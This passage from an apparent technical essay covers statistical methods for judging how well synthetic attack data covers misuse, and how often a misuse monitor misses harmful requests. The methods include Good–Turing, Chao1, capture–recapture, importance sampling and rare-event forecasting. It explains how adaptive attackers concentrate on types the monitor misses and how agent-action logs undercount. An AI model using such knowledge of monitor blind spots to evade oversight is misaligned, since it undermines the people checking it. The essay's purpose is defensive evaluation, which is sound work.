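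The evidence for diversity in particular is weaker than it might appear from the table. Deshpande and colleagues do not report how diversity alone correlates with AUROC, and adding it to the mean helped noticeably for only two faults. Steering strength also changed success, coherence and diversity together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Because rescaling is separate for each fault and method, the mean can help tune one generator but can't rank different ones.

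Filtering for diversity also has a downside, because it leaves fewer examples. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) trained text classifiers on ordinary subjects such as packaging and writing, and found that a more diverse dataset helped when enough examples remained but could hurt when too few did.

A cleaner experiment would change only the variety of the examples, holding their number, their labels and the false positive rate fixed. Qi and colleagues came fairly close when they doubled a fixed pool of attack strategies without adding training examples. Average recall rose by about two points, but they didn't match the false positive rates. The result suggests that more varied framings help modestly, but it doesn't show that a higher n-gram or embedding score would bring the same benefit.

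### Which measure to use

The quick measures are better at exposing a bad dataset than at confirming a good one. Finding an empty cell or thousands of near-copies is a good reason to fix the data before training, but high scores only justify training and testing a monitor.

| Question | Measure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Does every listed harm have an example? | Share of cells filled | Harms not on the list, and cells with too few examples |
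| Do a few listed harms dominate? | Gini–Simpson index | Near-copies within a cell |
| Does the wording repeat? | N-gram diversity or compression ratio, at equal length | New words for an old request |
| How different are the texts in meaning? | Mean embedding distance and Vendi score, at equal sample size | Differences that the embedding ignores, and varied nonsense |
| Do the examples resemble real misuse? | Reference recall, compared with the seed examples alone | Misuse that nobody has caught |
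| Do the examples improve the monitor? | Recall on kinds of misuse left out of training, at a fixed false positive rate | Kinds of misuse missing from the test |

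## Estimating how much has not been seen

Taxonomy coverage leaves out harms that nobody has listed, but a developer can learn something about them from how often the known types repeat. If a generator's last 1,000 harmful examples all belong to types that have appeared dozens of times, it will probably produce few new types. If many types have appeared only once, there are probably others it hasn't produced yet. Statisticians use this idea to estimate the number of unseen types and the missing mass, which is the probability that the next example belongs to an unseen type. With synthetic examples, though, these estimates describe what the generator would write next, which may be quite different from what attackers would send.

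### Types seen once

Suppose a generator independently writes 1,000 harmful examples. A labeller sorts them into 37 types, of which eight appear exactly once and four exactly twice. With $f_1$ as the number of types seen once and $n$ as the number of samples, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{8}{1000} = 0.8\%.$$

The next example therefore has about a 1 in 125 chance of belonging to a new type. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to code breaking at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good worked on it with Alan Turing. Good published the method in 1953.

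The formula works because a type seen once only narrowly escaped being missed. If a type has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples miss it and the next one hits it is $p(1-p)^n$. The chance that it appears exactly once in $n$ samples is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, and dividing this by $n$ gives almost the same quantity. Adding over all types,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{f_1}{n}\Big] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \approx \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n = \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}].$$

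The estimate does not require knowing how many types exist or how common they are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites a guarantee that the error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for any distribution, apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 samples that is about three percentage points, so the guarantee alone is not much help here. The typical error is smaller, at about $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen twice. Here that is 0.4 points, still half of the estimate. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small relative error without further assumptions about the distribution.

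The Chao1 formula estimates how many types exist. With $S$ types seen so far,

$$\hat S = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 37 + \frac{64}{8} = 45.$$

The estimate depends heavily on a few small counts. If two types had been seen exactly twice, rather than four types, the estimate would be 53. A bias-corrected version, $S + f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, gives about 43 for the original counts and still works when $f_2$ is zero.

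Chao1 estimates the minimum number of types. If a million more types together made up 0.001% of the generator's output, probably none of them would appear in 1,000 samples. They would also barely change the missing mass, so the missing mass is safer to estimate than the total number of types.

### From fuzzers to language models

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme treats each input as an insect caught in a forest, and the input's path through the software as the insect's species.

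This helps testers estimate how much risk remains after a week of testing that found no bugs, which they otherwise judge by experience. If each input that exposes a bug counts as a species of its own and none has appeared, all such inputs belong to the missing mass, so $f_1/n$ is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug.

Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The fuzzer, AFL, learns from its earlier inputs, so its samples are not independent. The estimates still had fairly low bias and improved as testing went on. That is mildly encouraging for attack generators, which also learn as they go, but kinds of harm are not as clearly defined as the paths inputs take through a program, which software can identify exactly.

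Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) also gives formulas for predicting the results of further sampling. In the example, another 1,000 samples would reveal about five of the eight unseen types estimated by Chao1 and reduce the missing mass from 0.8% to about 0.3%. A developer could use these forecasts to decide whether to run the generator for longer or switch to another one.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces KnowSum, a method in which a language model repeatedly lists items such as theorems or diseases. KnowSum checks each answer against reference databases, merges different names for the same item, and counts how often each item appears. It then estimates how many items the model would name if it gave 100 times as many further answers. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the estimated total was 1,189. The same steps could estimate how many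 kinds of attack a generator would eventually write, although forecasts become much less reliable further ahead.

Some of the estimates contradict each other. For Mistral 7B, the estimated total was 1,723 for diseases that affect particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for diseases of all kinds, which include the first group. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimates imply 95 unseen diseases in the narrower group and none in the wider one.

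Part of the problem is probably how far the forecast reaches. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) explains that without assumptions about the distribution, forecasts can extend only to a multiple of the sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size. The disease sample had 150,000 answers, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 12, well short of the forecast's multiple of 100. Each response also listed 50 diseases, and if the model avoids repeating itself within a list, the samples are not independent.

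Longer forecasts need an assumption about how quickly rare types thin out. A common choice is a power law, for which Eriksson recommends the simple estimate

$$\text{new types} \approx S\big((1+r)^{f_1/S} - 1\big),$$

where $r$ is the size of the future sample relative to the present one. For the 37 types above, 100,000 more samples would reveal about 63 new ones, compared with the eight from Chao1. The two don't conflict, since Chao1 gives only a minimum, but 1,000 samples contain little information about which figure is closer.

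*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses Chao1 to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt remain undiscovered. Spangher and colleagues collected pieces from web searches, a language model's suggestions and an existing prompt optimiser, then used the estimate to forecast how much better the prompt could become. They point out that the forecast covers only what these sources have yet to produce, and that an undiscovered piece could have an unexpectedly large effect. Likewise, one of the eight unseen types of misuse could do more damage than all 37 known ones.

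### What counts as one type

All these estimates depend on how the labeller groups the examples. Suppose one of the 37 types is forged medical documents, with 40 examples. If the labeller counted each of the 40 as its own type because the wording differs, $f_1$ would rise from 8 to 48 and the estimated missing mass from 0.8% to 4.8%. If the labeller merged the eight types seen once into larger ones, the estimate would fall to zero. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether a type means a wording, a framing or a kind of harm, and an estimate for one does not apply to the others.

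Labelling mistakes have a similar effect. If ten of the 1,000 examples are harmless texts that the label check missed, and each looks odd enough to be given its own type, $f_1$ rises to 18 and the estimate more than doubles. The problem grows as real discoveries become rarer. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that a checker with a constant error rate can eventually accept invalid examples faster than new valid ones.

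The generator's behavior can make the estimated missing mass misleadingly low or high. If the generator keeps producing the same type of attack, no type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which looks like complete coverage. If the generator is told to avoid repetition, the estimate can be too high. For example, if it wrote one example of each of 37 types and nothing else, the estimate would be 100% even if no other types existed.

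Avestimehr and colleagues therefore treat Good–Turing as a measure of variety within one batch from the current generator. For a developer who retrains the generator on its successes, a more useful quantity is the chance that its next output is valid and new compared with everything in the archive. Retraining can make that chance very small even when some types remain unfound, because the generator increasingly produces types already found. Keeping the retrained generator close to a fixed, broader one limits this effect.

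New types take more and more samples to find. Avestimehr and colleagues show that when the probabilities of types follow a power law with exponent $\alpha > 1$, finding $D$ distinct types takes a number of samples proportional to $D^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, finding twice as many types takes four times as many samples.

### Two generators and their overlap

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two sources. Suppose one generator finds 30 types, another finds 24, and 18 are common to both. The first generator found 18 of the second one's 24 types, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all types, the total is

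$$\hat N = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40.$$

Together the generators found 36, so about four remain. The Chapman formula, which corrects for small counts, gives almost the same answer:

$$\hat N = \frac{(30+1)(24+1)}{18+1} - 1 \approx 39.8.$$

The calculation assumes that one generator finding a type doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. This is unlikely to hold for language models trained on similar text, especially if they refuse the same requests. If another 20 types exist that neither generator will write, the true total is 60, but the counts are still 30, 24 and 18, so the estimate is still 40.

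Even when every type can be found, the estimate is too low if some types are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 30 easy types that each generator finds 80% of the time and 30 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each generator finds 27 types and they share 19.5, so the estimate is about 37 instead of 60. Easy types account for 19.2 of the 19.5 shared types.

Other problems raise the estimate. If the developer aims the second generator at whatever the first one missed, the overlap shrinks and the formula gives a higher estimate of unseen types. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study that estimated the number of links between mathematical results from citations by label and by name. Authors usually need only one of the two, so only 21.4% of the links cited by label were also cited by name. This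 inflated the estimate, as did false matches between names.

### A record that fails for different reasons

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture–recapture as a way to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when every log was incomplete, using cases where the true total was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and interrupted two kinds of activity log by shutting down their relays at the same time. A third record, which showed the final state of the environment, missed about 40% of the actions, mostly because later actions had overwritten or undone them.

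Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 because of technical faults. In the remaining 277, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions 269 times when the estimate used the final state, but only 10 times when it used the two activity logs alone. The logs had lost many of the same actions in the same interruption, so their overlap made them look far more complete than they were. The runs had 316 to 353 actions, and the estimate from the logs alone was on average 54 too low.

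The final state helped because an action's chance of appearing in it had little to do with whether the logs had missed that action. Over all 277 runs, the two activity logs recorded 76,617 actions, and the final state showed 46,294 of these, or 60.4%. It also showed 9,223 actions that both logs had missed. If the final state showed about 60.4% of all the actions the logs missed, roughly 6,000 more were in no record. The true number was 6,252.

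The 97% success rate comes from one experimental system whose runs reused some of the same sessions, and it falls to 90% if the 23 discarded runs are counted as failures. In an earlier simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before, so nothing in the output showed the problem.

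A second language model is therefore a poor second source for a developer whose first generator is a language model. Reports from victims or outside investigators would be better, because a model's refusals and favourite phrasings don't directly affect their contents. These reports still omit misuse that nobody notices, and the developer would have to match the reported cases to the generated types accurately, which is much harder than matching log entries that have identification codes.

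### From the generator to attackers

The most serious objection to applying these estimates to misuse is that they measure what the generator produces rather than what attackers send. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, noting that an estimate covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate and the bugs the checker can recognise, and so describes the risk from an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer. Likewise, a missing mass of 0.8% means that 0.8% of the generator's future output would belong to unseen types, but attackers may send those types much more often.

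Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces type $x$, $P(x)$ the probability that an attacker uses it, and $U$ the set of unseen types. If $P(x)$ is at most $w$ times $Q(x)$ for every unseen type, then

$$P(U) = \sum_{x \in U} \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x) \le w\,Q(U).$$

The table applies this to the example.

| Attackers favour unseen types by a factor of at most | Largest possible share of misuse from unseen types |
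|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 125 or more | No useful limit |

In the million-request example, a fifth of the harmful requests came from the tail. The generator's missing mass could still be only 0.8% if attackers use the unseen types 25 times as often as the generator produces them. The error is multiplied by the same factor, so the typical error of 0.4 percentage points becomes 10 percentage points.

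Nobody can measure $w$ from the generated examples, because it depends on how often attackers use types that the developer has never seen. If the generator never produces a type that attackers use, $w$ is infinite however long the generator runs, and the bound no longer limits the risk. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a simple case in which the training data are spread evenly over $n$ outcomes and the test data over the same $n$ plus one more. The ratio for the extra outcome is infinite, although it makes up only $1/(n+1)$ of the test data. The risk can therefore be small even when the ratio is infinite, but nobody can tell from the training data alone whether it is.

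The obvious remedy is to sample real use instead. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates how long a developer should audit a new model's interactions with users before unseen failures become unlikely enough. A developer who checks $f_1/n$ every day and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. The paper accounts for this with an "anytime-valid" bound, which holds however often the developer checks and whenever they stop. But people who test a system before release may behave differently from those who misuse it later.

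Sampling misuse from live traffic requires a lot of review. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, reviewers would have to read 10,000 random requests to find one on average, and ten million to collect 1,000. Using only cases that the monitor flagged would require much less review, but would exclude any type of misuse that the monitor always misses. Good–Turing would then estimate the missing mass only for types the monitor can detect, and give no bound for the rest.

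### Attackers who change what they send

Attackers do not need to know which types are unseen in order to end up using them. Suppose their first attempts follow the generator's distribution exactly, so 0.8% belong to unseen types. The monitor catches 98% of familiar types and 30% of unseen ones. The shares of attempts that get through are

$$0.992 \times 0.02 = 1.98\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.008 \times 0.70 = 0.56\%.$$

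Unseen types make up about 22% of successful attempts, 27 times their original share of 0.8%. If every attacker who fails draws again at random until something works, about 22% of attackers will end up with an unseen type. If they then share what worked, the next attackers may start with those types, and the 0.8% figure would no longer be accurate even for first attempts.

New users and new model abilities can also change the distribution, even if nobody adapts to the monitor. A low estimate of missing mass from last year's misuse is weak evidence about a model that can now carry out whole tasks by itself. For these reasons, missing mass is more useful for judging when a particular generator has little new left to produce than for predicting how much misuse a monitor will miss.

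### When a test finds no misses

Sometimes the developer wants to know how often the monitor misses harmful inputs, whatever their type. If it flags all $n$ harmful examples in a test, the true miss rate $p$ could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no misses in 1,000 independent trials, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.3%. This bound is tighter than the 0.8% from Good–Turing because it covers only misses, while the missing mass also includes new types that the monitor would catch.

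The upper limit on the miss rate depends on how many test examples are independent. Suppose 300 examples consist of ten templates with 30 requests each, and the monitor always catches either every request in a template or none. The test then has ten independent trials instead of 300, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. The limit also applies only to the distribution the test examples came from, so it has to grow by $w$ when attackers use a different one.

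Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts without one. Researchers have ways to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, but each requires additional information or assumptions.

### Searching for failures without losing count

Importance sampling deliberately looks for failures and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of interest and $q(x)$ another one that produces failures more often. Then

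$$P_p(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right].$$

Suppose failures have a total probability of one in a million under $p$ and one in ten under $q$, with the same relative probabilities under both. About 100 of 1,000 samples from $q$ will be failures, each with a weight of $10^{-6}/10^{-1} = 10^{-5}$. Adding these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate of one in a million, while 1,000 samples from $p$ would almost certainly contain no failures.

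Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran about 4.3 billion samples for each model and input distribution.

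Importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extend it into the tail, without having to find an input that causes the failure. These did better than ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is available. An attack generator could provide $q$, the probability that it produces a given text, but the developer of a misuse monitor has no formula for $p$, the probability that a real attacker sends that text. Without $p$, even 1,000 successful attacks don't show how often anyone would use them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses another language model to define the distribution of prompts. This makes the probability of failure well defined, but only for prompts drawn from that model.

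Importance sampling also returns zero when the search finds nothing. This is a serious weakness, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found it to be common for the rarest events. The paper's alternative reaches a failure through a series of easier steps. For example, if 10% of samples pass the first of six thresholds, and 10% of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the overall probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. At each step, the method discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies with Langevin moves. It works on the model's activations, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution represents the real activations.

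Their method did better than the strongest earlier method on activations in two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a monitor is safe enough might reasonably prefer overestimates.

### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

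Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each query gets a harmful answer. This probability can be above zero even if one attempt fails. The highest probabilities in a small test help predict how likely a larger set of queries is to get a harmful answer.

Let $Q(n)$ be the success probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$,

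$$-\ln Q(n) = C n^{-k}.$$

The forecasting method comes from extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Suppose one query in 100 succeeds more than 0.01% of the time, and one in 1,000 succeeds more than 0.1% of the time. If $Q$ is the success rate, $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more, once for each further tenfold increase in queries, gives a forecast that the best query in 100,000 succeeds about 2% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test, with both $-\ln Q$ and the number of queries on log scales.

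The researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, success meant producing one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because its probability was easy to calculate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones.

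Jones and colleagues assume that queries have the same distribution in the test as in later use, and that attackers do not adapt. They suggest running the forecasts continuously during deployment, which would let a developer update them as the queries change.

A monitor developer could try something similar with the monitor's scores. The danger comes from harmful requests that score unusually low. The ten lowest scores in a test of 1,000 harmful requests might help forecast the lowest score among 100,000, and whether it would fall below the threshold. The method would need separate testing because a monitor's scores may not follow the same curve. The ten lowest scores also come from kinds of misuse already in the test. A new kind could score much lower for an unrelated reason, which a curve fitted to the familiar examples would not predict.
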